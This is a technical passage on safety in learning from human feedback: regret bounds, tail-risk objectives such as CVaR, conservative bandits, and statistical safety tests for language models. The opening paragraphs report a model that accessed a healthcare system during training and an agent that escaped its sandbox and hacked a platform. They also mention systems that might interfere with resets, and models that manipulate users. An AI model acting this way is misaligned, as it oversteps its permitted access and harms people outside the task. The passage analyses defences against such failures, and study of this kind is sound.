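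The breach would barely change an average over all those runs. Even a loss of 100,000 units would add only 0.0001 per run over a billion runs. The breach also happened before any release. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the unauthorized access during internal training and evaluation, and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model lacked the safeguards of public products. A regret bound allows most errors to occur early in learning, on the assumption that they are tolerable then. If a model can reach outside systems during training, its early errors may affect people who never agreed to take part.

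Developers can reply that they control the stakes. Running a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, lowers ρ by limiting what the model can reach. This is the most direct remedy, but it works only while the isolation holds. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The datacenter in the debate sketch has no outside connection, which should make escape harder, though Buhl and colleagues list escape and malicious code in the agent's output among the threats to rule out. Complete isolation also makes an agent less useful. An agent that researches medical spending, for example, could use only data that people had already collected for it.

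Resets keep small errors from accumulating across runs. They help if sabotage takes many steps, but they cannot undo effects outside the sandbox. Resetting the agent after the Medicare breach would not have recovered the files it had read. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a system might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

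Slow rollout reduces the number of decisions a system makes before anyone notices a fault. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and people need 54 days to notice an error, so the agent makes k = 54,000 decisions in that time. Ignoring constants, Christiano's bound becomes informative only after about 8,000 years. Making a tenth as many decisions per day would shorten this to 800 years, and noticing errors 10 times faster instead would shorten it to 80 years. Faster detection helps more, but neither change makes the bound practical here.

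Slow rollout does not lower ρ, since the first decision can be as harmful as any later one. A slow rollout works best against common faults, because a small trial is likely to reveal them. But if an agent deletes a database once in a million decisions, a trial of 10,000 decisions has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem.

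## Rare bad runs, rare bad outputs and tail-risk objectives

An expected regret bound averages over runs as well as rounds, so it can be small despite two kinds of rare disaster. A learner that usually does well may occasionally rule out the best response early and show a worse one for the rest of the run. Or training may go well but produce a model that gives a terrible answer once in 100,000 responses. More exploration makes bad runs rarer, but it does little about bad outputs if the objective gives them almost no weight, so some researchers change the objective.

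### The distribution of regret over runs

Fan and Glynn study optimized algorithms, which play each inferior arm as rarely as the Lai–Robbins bound allows. Suppose two arms have normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by 0.1. The regret of such an algorithm over a million rounds is typically about 276, give or take 105, according to limit theorems from Fan and Glynn's earlier work. If regret itself were normally distributed, a regret of 10,000 would be practically impossible.

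The actual distribution has a much longer tail. For normal rewards, Fan and Glynn prove that

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for any x from a small power of T up to a fixed share of T. The sign ≈ means that both sides shrink at the same power of x, so the formula can be off by constants and logarithms. In the example, very roughly one run in 10,000 or 100,000 has a regret above 10,000, and about one in a million spends most of its rounds on the worse arm. An algorithm with logarithmic expected regret cannot have a much heavier tail, because runs with regret above x add at least x × P(regret > x) to the average. Optimized algorithms therefore come close to the heaviest tail that their expected regret permits.

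Suppose a company gives each of 100 million users a separate learner that runs for 10,000 rounds, and about one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong. Developers who simulated 1,000 runs would probably see no bad ones, but about 10,000 users would get an assistant that settles on an inferior answer and keeps giving it.

These runs increase the higher moments of regret. For any p above 1, the mean of regret raised to the power p grows at least roughly as fast as T^(p−1). Mean squared regret therefore grows about as fast as T, although mean regret grows only as log T. A run with regret close to T has squared regret close to T² and occurs with probability about 1/T, so such runs add about T to the mean square.

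### Giving up on the best arm

Large regret usually begins with bad luck. If the best arm's first few rewards are low, the learner rates that arm as inferior and rarely plays it again, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake.

In the example with normal rewards, a learner that estimates that an arm trails by s plays it about 2 log T/s² times in T rounds. For the best arm to appear to trail by s, its average over those plays must fall s + 0.1 below its true mean. Ignoring smaller factors, this has probability T^(−((s + 0.1)/s)²).

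| How far the best arm seems to trail | Plays in a million rounds | Power of 1/T | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,763 | 4 | 1 in 10^24 |
| 1 | 28 | 1.21 | 1 in 18 million |
| 3 | 3 | 1.07 | 1 in 2.6 million |

The learner is therefore most likely to abandon the best arm when that arm's first few plays go very badly. It could also overrate the worse arm for most of the run, but that would require good luck over hundreds of thousands of plays, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the learner's estimates of the inferior arms are almost always accurate.

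Binary rewards, such as clicks, limit bad luck because no reward is lower than zero. Suppose the better of two headlines attracts 10% of readers and the other 6%. The learner gives up on the better one for the rest of a million-round run if about 223 readers in a row ignore it, which happens about once in 16 billion runs. If the other headline attracts 9.9%, about 133 readers in a row are enough, and the chance rises to about one in 1.2 million. The tail is then close to 1/x again, but the learner loses at most 1,000 clicks because the two headlines are nearly equal.

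Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to rewards that need not follow a known family of distributions. They prove an upper bound on the tail for an optimized algorithm, and a tighter one that matches the known lower bound when rewards take finitely many values, such as ratings from one to five stars. They also show that the condition behind the exact 1/x tail fails for two widely studied classes, rewards within a fixed range and rewards with a bounded moment. In one of their examples, the best arm always gives a reward of exactly 1, so the learner never sees low early rewards that could lead it to abandon that arm.

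All these theorems concern learners that observe numerical rewards. A duel also has a binary result, but it provides evidence about two arms, so the exponents do not carry over directly. Dueling algorithms can still fail in a similar way. For example, Interleaved Filter can drop the best arm, with probability at most 1/T.

### Slightly wrong assumptions and extra exploration

Optimized algorithms gather just enough evidence to keep expected regret logarithmic, so they have no margin if rewards are noisier than expected. Fan and Glynn analyze KL-UCB, which gives each arm an optimistic estimate and plays the arm with the highest one. If the version for normal rewards assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ₀², then

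P(plays of the worse arm > x) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

When the true variance is larger, the expected number of such plays grows at least roughly as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²) instead of log T. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this is √T, or 1,000 plays over a million rounds. If it is ten times the assumed one, growth is close to linear, with about 250,000 plays over the same period. If it is only 10% larger than the assumed one, the exponent is about 0.09, and T^0.09 overtakes log T only after more than 10^17 rounds.

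Streaks can do more harm than extra variance. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the better arm succeeds 80% of the time and the other 70%. If the better arm's results are independent, the tail falls as x^(−1.34). If it instead succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the tail falls only as x^(−0.58). Ignoring constants, this raises the chance that a million-round run goes mostly to the worse arm from about one in 100 million to one in 3,000. Human feedback could easily contain such streaks, for instance when a tired rater judges many responses in a row.

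Fan and Glynn make the tail lighter by widening the confidence bounds, so that the learner explores more. It plays inferior arms 1 + b times as often, and the tail falls as x^(−(1+b)) or faster. With b = 1, the expected regret in the first example doubles from about 276 to 553, while the chance of a run with linear regret falls from roughly one in a million to one in a trillion. Regret also stays logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed variance. In the example with streaks, 75% more exploration brings the tail back to about 1/x. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can guarantee the lighter tail across a class of problems without this increase in expected regret.

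Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm the inferior arms do. In the earlier example, where a learner needs about 8 plays of a poor arm in a million rounds, b = 1 raises this to about 16. If the poor arm only gives dull answers, eight more of them are worth accepting to avoid a wasted run. But if each of those answers could injure someone, setting b = 1 doubles the expected number of injuries in ordinary runs.

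### Measuring the worst outputs

A run can go well and still end with a model that occasionally gives a terrible response. To give such responses more weight, a developer can replace the average loss with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within the worst share α of cases. For a loss L,

CVaR_α(L) = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/α }.

Here c is a threshold, and only losses above it add to the second term. Suppose that out of 1,000 responses, 990 have a loss of 0, eight have a loss of 1, and two have a loss of 10. The average loss is 0.028. The worst 1% is the ten responses with nonzero loss, which average 2.8, and setting c = 1 in the formula gives the same value, 1 + 0.018/0.01 = 2.8. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible loss.

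For an agent that takes several steps, static CVaR is the average total loss in the worst fraction α of tasks. With nested CVaR, the agent plans at each step for the worst α of what could follow. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each of which fails independently 10% of the time, and α is 10%. The static CVaR is 1.1, the average number of failures in the worst 10% of tasks. The nested CVaR is 2, because the agent plans for a failure at both steps, although this happens in only 1% of tasks. With ten steps, it would plan for a failure at every step, which has a probability of one in 10 billion.

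Planning for such unlikely events makes learning slow. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves regret bounds for nested CVaR that grow as the square root of the number of tasks K. The bounds also contain the factor √(α^(−(H+1))), where H is the number of steps. For α = 10% and ten steps, this factor is about 316,000. The paper also proves a lower bound for a linear version of the problem, with a factor of about 31,600 for the same α and H, so exponential growth in H is unavoidable in general.

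### Tail-risk regret from comparisons

Comparisons limit which risk measures a learner can use. If people compare only whole attempts at a task, many ways of dividing the reward among the steps fit the same data. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill et al., 2024) therefore requires that two attempts with the same total reward count equally. It shows that static CVaR satisfies this requirement, as does a form of nested CVaR that uses only the final reward.

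Their algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the data on people's preferences and the effects of actions. It then runs the two remaining policies whose risk-adjusted values could differ most, and people choose which result they prefer. Regret counts both policies. Chen and colleagues' method instead takes one side of each comparison from a random reference, and Zhao and colleagues point out that regret would grow linearly if it counted that side.

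For static CVaR, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound over K tasks is

(1/α) × (S²AH^(3/2) + d) × √K,

where S is the number of situations the agent can be in, A is the number of actions, and d is the number of features that determine the reward. The factor 1/α makes caution expensive, since moving from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% multiplies the bound by 100. The nested bound also depends on the rarest situation that any policy can reach. If some policy reaches a situation only once in a million tasks, the bound contains a factor of 1,000. Zhao and colleagues construct problems in which this dependence on rare situations is unavoidable.

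Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with four situations, three actions and six steps, running 50 simulations at each of four risk levels from 5% to 40%. Regret grew linearly at first and then leveled off, and they report much lower regret in bad scenarios than for two earlier algorithms. The bound is far looser than these results suggest. At α = 5%, it stays above the largest possible regret until about 50 million tasks. They also adapted the method to a simulated running robot, using 10,000 comparisons computed from the robot's rewards rather than human judgments.

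A bound on CVaR regret still has the limits of other regret bounds. It allows many bad responses early in learning, and the nested version does not cover a fraction δ of runs.

### Training language models on their worst responses

One approach compares the whole distribution of harm before and after training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Safe RLHF, which rewards helpfulness while limiting the average harm score, or "cost". The paper's method, RAD, ranks the harm scores of a model's responses from lowest to highest and compares them with the reference policy's scores at each rank. If the new model's score is no higher at any rank, its harm is no greater in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Its average harm score and its CVaR at every level are then no higher either.

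Full dominance is hard to enforce, so RAD requires the weighted improvements to add up to at least κ:

∫ w(q) × max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

Here Q(q) is the cost at rank q, where q runs from 0 for the lowest cost to 1 for the highest, and w(q) is the weight on that rank. Putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a constraint related to CVaR.

The constraint counts improvements but ignores deteriorations. Suppose κ is 10 and the weights cover the worst 10% of responses. If nine tenths of these improve by 20 and the worst tenth deteriorates by 1,000, the left side is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which exceeds κ, so the model passes. But its CVaR has risen by 100 − 18 = 82. So the constraint guarantees a lower tail cost only if deteriorations disappear, which Chittepu and colleagues say typically happens towards the end of training.

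The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Training | Responses the cost model judged safe |
|---|---|
| Imitation only (the reference policy) | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weight on all ranks | 92% |
| RAD, weight on the highest costs (CVaR) | 97% |

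The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and Safe RLHF's responses more often had the higher helpfulness score. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, another language model rated the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 29% of cases and more harmful in 25%, a weak advantage given the variation between runs. The percentages in the table come from the cost model used in training, so they would not reveal kinds of harm that this model fails to detect.

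Different uses call for different degrees of caution, and earlier methods trained a separate model for each degree. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train one model that takes the risk level α as an input. For each prompt and risk level, a small network predicts the threshold c in the CVaR formula, and training concentrates on responses that score below it. They trained a 70-million-parameter model at five risk levels from 10% to 90% and tested it at levels in between. The table shows results on a safety task, where higher scores mean less harm.

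| Model | Average over the worst 20% | Average over the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model thus did about as well as the best specialized one at each level. On this task, training for the worst 10% was better even on the broader measure. When the models had to write positive film reviews, the same approach raised the score on the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score on the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, although results varied widely between runs.

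This objective gives little weight to rare catastrophes, for two reasons. First, the smallest risk level in training is 10%, and a response that occurs once in 100,000 makes up only one in 10,000 of the worst 10%. Second, the objective takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If the model always gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in 10,000, that prompt has a weight of only 0.0001. RAD avoids the second problem by pooling the costs of responses to all prompts, so responses to a bad prompt can make up part of the tail.

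### Caution about whom or what

Using CVaR also requires choosing which source of variation to consider. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) modifies Nash learning by replacing a policy's average chance of winning against its opponent with a risk measure. This measure can apply to variation across prompts, responses, groups of people, or the opponent's answers. The main analysis applies it to the opponent's answers.

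The choice can reverse the result. In the earlier example of a political dispute, 50% of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 1% rank them A, C, B, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to give either of the other two answers, and that the risk measure is the average over the worst half of cases.

| What the worst half refers to | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning |
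|---|---|---|
| The opponent's answers | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| The users | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Caution about opponents favors A, because A never loses a majority vote, while caution about users strongly favors B, because nearly half of them rank A last. But a learner can be cautious about users only if it has data that link choices to people or groups.

A risk measure makes the game harder to analyze, because one side's risk-adjusted gain no longer equals the other side's loss. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the game still has a single equilibrium, in which both sides use the same policy, so developers can train one model against itself instead of training two. Small samples give biased estimates of most risk measures, so the researchers add a correction that tracks this bias during training. They report better safety results with no significant fall in the average win rate.

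The users with the lowest win rates are not necessarily the ones harmed most, though. Horwitz and colleagues cite models that learn to manipulate a small share of users as one of the harms that motivate their work. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, such users rewarded the assistant for harmful encouragement, so they would not be among its least satisfied users.

### When CVaR prefers the rare disaster

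Suppose losses do measure harm correctly. Policy X causes a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.00001 per response, and policy Y causes a loss of 1.1 with probability 0.01. Otherwise, neither causes any loss. Over a million responses, X causes about 10 disasters and Y about 10,000 minor losses.

| Share of worst cases | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary average) | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
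| 0.1% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1.1 |

At the worst 1%, X has a lower CVaR than Y, even though X is the policy that causes disasters. X's worst 1% contains 999 harmless responses for every disaster, so its average loss is 1,000/1,000 = 1. In Y's worst 1%, every loss is 1.1. Y has the lower CVaR once α falls below about 0.9%. In general, if a disaster is rarer than α and nothing else goes wrong, CVaR is the average loss divided by α, so it offers no more protection than the average does.

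Choosing a smaller α helps only if the disaster's recorded loss reflects its size. If losses are inferred from comparisons, occasional misclicks can limit that recorded loss to about 6.9, as in the fatal-dose example. X then scores 0.069 at α = 0.1%, and the criterion prefers X again. Only an α below about 0.006% would reverse this preference.

A small α also requires far more data. In a test of 10,000 responses, there is a 90% chance that X causes no disaster, and its estimated CVaR is then zero at every level. Developers would need about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. In Zhao and colleagues' bound for static CVaR, an α of 0.001% multiplies the regret by 100,000. Prompts designed to provoke harm, like those in HarmBench, can reveal a disaster sooner by making it more likely. But CVaR depends on the failure rate in ordinary use, which such prompts do not measure.

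## Baseline guarantees and high-confidence safety tests

A company with an acceptable system may want a better one, but only if performance never drops too far during the search. A regret bound does not guarantee this, because a learner can satisfy it by performing badly at first and well later. Some researchers therefore require more than low regret or high reward. The learner may have to perform nearly as well as a trusted baseline while it learns, or a finished model may have to pass a statistical test before release.

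### A floor under total reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% short of its current revenue at any point. The learner has a default arm, the current design, with a known mean reward μ₀, and K alternatives. After every round t, it must satisfy

μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

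where α is the share of revenue the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Each round with the default arm adds αμ₀ to it, and each round with an arm worse than (1 − α)μ₀ uses some of it up.

Suppose the default design attracts 10% of visitors and α is 10%. Each default round adds 0.01 clicks to the budget. Showing a new design would use up 0.09 if it attracted nobody, so the learner has to show the default nine times for each early trial. Once there is enough data to be confident that a new design attracts some visitors, trying it uses up less of the budget and the learner can explore faster.

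Wu and colleagues' algorithm picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. It then works out the lowest budget consistent with the data if it played that arm. If this is negative, it plays the default arm instead. With high probability, the constraint holds in every round and, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most

√(KT) + K/(αμ₀).

For 10 alternatives, a million rounds, α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the two terms are about 3,160 and 200. A simpler method plays the default until the budget can cover any later losses, then explores. This multiplies the first term by 1/(αμ₀), raising it to about 63,000. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra K/(αμ₀) in the worst case. If the company tolerated a loss of only 0.1%, this term would rise from 200 to 20,000.

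The constraint applies to the arms' mean rewards, so actual revenue can still fall below the floor by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) addresses this by applying the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives.

### Carrying the floor over to comparisons

A learner that sees only comparisons has no rewards to add up. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) instead scores each item by the probability that people would choose it over the best item available in that round. The best item scores 0.5, and an item that people would choose over it 40% of the time scores 0.4. The learner shows two items per round, and only the higher score counts. After every round, the learner's total score so far must be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

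Comparisons leave a constant in the rewards undetermined, but this doesn't affect scores, which depend only on differences in reward. The constant is a problem for an older safety test from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which adds up the lowest rewards consistent with the data. Deb and colleagues construct a problem in which this test fails. In it, α = 0.1 and each round offers two items with rewards between 0.5 and 0.725. The baseline is the worse of the two, so every pair the learner could show is safe. The learner also knows the baseline's exact reward.

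But the comparisons would look the same if every reward were 0.5 lower. The test allows for this possibility when valuing new items but counts the baseline at its full reward, so new items seem nearly worthless however often they win. The learner must therefore use the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, and its regret grows linearly. Deb and colleagues note that valuing new items relative to the baseline would avoid the problem.

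### The safety budget, round by round

Their algorithm for linear rewards builds on the one that shows the two promising items whose difference in reward is most uncertain. From the same confidence ellipsoid, it computes a limit c on how far any promising item's reward can fall short of the best. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4, so the better item in the pair scores at least 0.5 − c/4. If s is the baseline's score, each round works as follows:

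1. Find the most uncertain promising pair and compute c.
2. Work out what the budget would be after adding 0.5 − c/4 − (1 − α)s. If the result is zero or more, show the pair and update the budget.
3. Otherwise, show the baseline next to a promising partner and add αs to the budget.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the baseline scores 0.4 in every round. The budget starts at zero. The required score is 0.36, so a promising pair changes the budget by 0.14 − c/4, and a fallback adds 0.04.

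| Round | Limit c | Change if the promising pair is shown | Pair shown | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.06 | Baseline and partner | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.02 | Promising pair | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.48 | +0.02 | Promising pair | 0.04 |

In round 1, choosing the promising pair would make the budget negative, so the learner falls back. In round 2, the pair may still score below 0.36, but the budget covers the difference. By round 3, the pair's estimate is certain enough that choosing it adds to the budget. In a real run, c would take far more rounds to fall this much.

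In step 3, the learner pairs the baseline with the promising item whose difference from the baseline is most uncertain. Comparing the baseline with itself would teach the learner nothing when it most needs information, so it could get stuck. By the triangle inequality, the chosen comparison is at least half as uncertain as the one the learner rejected. Any choice of partner satisfies the constraint because the pair contains the baseline.

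### The cost of staying above the floor

Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every round and regret is at most on the order of

d√T/κ + Δd²/(κ²α²m²).

Here Δ is the largest possible gap between the baseline's reward and the best reward, m is the baseline's score when the gap is that large, and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function, as before. The second term is the regret that the constraint adds. It does not grow with T, and Deb and colleagues conclude that it is negligible over long horizons.

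The horizon may have to be extremely long before the first term exceeds the second. With 10 features, a reward range of 2, Δ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the first term is about 95,000 after a million rounds and the second is 12.7 million. The first becomes larger only after about 18 billion rounds. The limit on the number of fallbacks is about 25 million, so the theorem allows a learner to fall back in every round of a million-round run.

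Simulations gave much better results. Deb and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds on each of 50 random problems, both for linear rewards and for a more general class. For the general class, a second algorithm replaces the ellipsoid with online regression. The table gives the learner's total score as a share of the baseline's, averaged over the 50 runs.

| | Linear rewards | General rewards |
|---|---|---|
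| Required share | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Early share without the constraint | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the requirement without the constraint | About 100 | About 190 |
| Lowest share with the constraint | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret with the constraint, relative to without | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

Always showing the baseline would have produced 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret in the linear case and about 2.5 times in the general one. In further tests with other settings, the conservative learners' average share never fell below the requirement, though an average over 50 runs can hide violations in single runs. The researchers also tuned the algorithms by shrinking their uncertainty estimates, to a twentieth of the theoretical size in the linear case. The theorem does not cover the tuned versions, so the evidence for their safety is experimental.

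### What the constraint still allows

Because the constraint is cumulative, good rounds can offset bad ones. In the worked example, a learner that always shows the best item adds 0.14 to its budget per round. After a million such rounds, it could show two answers that everyone rejects in each of about 389,000 further rounds and still satisfy the constraint. The algorithm would not do this while its estimates are accurate, but in that case the constraint adds no protection beyond what the estimates already provide.

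Scoring only the better item has the same weakness as weak regret, since the item paired with the baseline can be a fatal drug dose. The fallback rule makes such pairs more likely early on because it selects a partner on which the learner has little data.

The learner also needs to know how good the baseline is. Deb and colleagues show that upper and lower limits on the baseline's score are enough, though they make the learner more cautious. If the learner knows only that the score lies between some minimum and 0.5, it must assume 0.5 when it considers a new pair. In the worked example, a pair then adds to the budget only when c is below 0.2, instead of 0.56. The limits must hold for each prompt, so a company needs to know more than its current model's average win rate. And if the current model answers some prompt dangerously, the learner may do so too, because the constraint requires only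 a share of the baseline's performance.

Fallback rounds are safe by this standard even if the preference model is wrong, provided the learner knows the baseline's score. The safety of other rounds depends on the Bradley–Terry model and on realizability. If either fails, c can be too small, and the learner will overestimate its budget. If preferences form a cycle, there may be no best item to define the scores. Deb and colleagues suggest measuring scores against a von Neumann winner in that case, but leave this to future work.

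### Constraints on every round

A stricter rule applies to each round separately, so good rounds cannot offset bad ones. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a version in which the expected reward of each chosen action must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's in that round. The learner may therefore choose an action only if it can tell beforehand that the action meets this threshold.

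With linear rewards, the learner can start near the baseline. Suppose the baseline's reward is 0.5, α is 0.1, and changing an action by some distance changes its reward by at most that distance. The learner can then try anything within 0.05 of the baseline without any data, and the results may show that it can safely go further. This works well for a price or a drug dose, which can change gradually, but less well for an assistant that manages servers, because changing one word in a command can make it delete a different folder. Deb and colleagues leave a per-round constraint for comparisons as an open problem.

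Even this rule applies to expected rewards. If the learner chooses at random and the rule covers the average over its random choices, with α = 0.1 it could give a worthless answer 10% of the time and the baseline's answer otherwise, and still satisfy the rule. To exclude disasters, the rule has to apply to each action the learner might choose, and the reward has to reflect how bad a disaster is.

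### Separate models of help and harm

Developers of language models more often constrain the trained model than each step of its training. In Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), raters choose the more helpful of two responses and, separately, the more harmful one. Developers fit a reward model to the first set of choices and a cost model to the second. Training then maximizes the average reward, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below zero. To do this, it subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and increases λ whenever the average cost is above zero. Raters therefore don't have to decide how much harm a helpful answer can justify.

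A limit on the average cost can allow rare severe harm, so RAD, from Chittepu and colleagues, constrains the whole distribution of costs. Safe RLHF also estimates the average from a sample, without guaranteeing that the true average meets the constraint.

### A safety test that can reject the model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a design for machine learning algorithms that limits the probability of returning an unsafe solution to a chosen δ and lets the algorithm return no solution at all. It has four steps:

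1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train a model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average.
3. Generate responses to the prompts set aside, and compute an upper confidence limit on the average cost.
4. Return the model if this limit is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case developers can keep the model they had.

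The test needs separate prompts because training checks the cost many times on the same data and may find a model that looks safe there by chance. The upper limit is the sample average plus t × (standard deviation)/√n, where n is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t distribution. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 10%, the upper limit is about 0.1 above the sample average. If τ is zero, a model with a sample average of −0.2 passes, and one with −0.05 fails.

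Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. For the smallest model, they repeated the procedure 30 times with 1,000 resampled training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 10%. It never returned a model with an average cost above zero. Every model also passed the safety test, so the procedure never used its option to return no model.

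They then trained a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 72,000 examples, set aside 4,000 for the test, and tried five thresholds from 0 down to −12. In a single trial, HC-RLHF's model met all five, while Safe RLHF's missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. A language model also compared both methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, and more helpful in 55 and less helpful in 30.

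### What the test certifies

The guarantee applies to the average of a learned cost, and the threshold has no fixed meaning. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out of HC-RLHF and fit the cost model to comparisons alone. Comparisons don't change if the same constant is added to every cost, so the data can't establish zero, −12 or any other value as the line between harmful and harmless responses.

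The cost model can also be wrong about particular responses. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a case in which a learned cost can err only by treating safe steps as unsafe. An evaluator watches an agent and labels a stretch of its behavior unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. Unsafe steps therefore appear only under that label, and a classifier that gives each step its most common label never mistakes them for safe ones. As a result, a policy that meets the cost limit by the learned cost also meets it by the true one. The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that every possible step appears in the feedback. The second assumption cannot hold for a language model with 10^500 possible responses.

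Rare disasters can also invalidate the confidence limit. Student's method assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. Suppose a model's responses have a cost of −1, except for one in 10,000 with a cost of 20,000. The true average is about 1, so the model should fail at τ = 0. But 4,000 test responses have a 67% chance of including no disaster. Every sampled cost is then −1, and the model passes. The chance of accepting this unsafe model is therefore at least 67%, although δ is 10%. Chittepu and colleagues mention an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any costs within a known range. In this example, any model would need at least 460 million test prompts to pass under that method.

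### How many trials a rare failure requires

If only severe failures matter, developers can count them directly instead of averaging costs. Suppose a model fails with probability p, independently on each trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance equals 5% when np = −log 0.05 ≈ 3. A test with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

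| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The 30 successful repetitions of HC-RLHF are barely enough to support a failure rate below 10%, and resampled training sets are not fully independent. Even if people had found no severe failures in the 4,000 test responses, a model that answers 100 million prompts a day could produce about 75,000 of them daily.

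To certify a failure rate of at most one in a million, developers need three million trials without a failure. A model that only just meets this standard has a 5% chance of passing, while one that fails once in 10 million responses has a 74% chance. If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so developers need about 4.7 million trials.

The test also depends on recognizing failures. If an automated judge misses half of them, a test that finds no failures gives a limit of 6/n, so it takes twice as many trials to establish the same limit. If the judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000, people have to review 3,000 false alarms in a test of three million.

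Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose a company tests 20 models, each of which fails once in a million responses, and releases the first that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. The same applies to HC-RLHF if developers respond to "No Solution Found" by retraining until some model passes.

Adding a monitor that blocks bad responses doesn't necessarily reduce the number of trials needed. If the model fails at most once in 1,000 responses and the monitor misses at most one failure in 1,000, then at most one response in a million is an unblocked failure. Each limit needs only 3,000 trials, though the combined confidence falls to 90%. But the monitor has to be tested on failures, and a model that fails once in 1,000 responses takes about three million responses to produce 3,000 of them. Developers can save time by writing failures themselves, but then the limit applies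 only to the kinds of failures they thought of.

### After the test

All these limits assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because harmful prompts can become more common and users can rephrase requests to avoid detection. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a certain kind of trick question, and the model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of these and to no other prompts. Its failure rate is one in a million. If the trick spreads online until it makes up 1% of prompts, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000, even though the model has not changed and the test was correct.

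A system that keeps learning changes its behavior, so each update needs a new test on fresh prompts. To keep a 95% guarantee over 100 updates, developers could allow each test a 0.05% chance of error. If a test of n trials finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 7.6/n instead of 3/n. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million would take 7.6 million trials per update, or 760 million in total.

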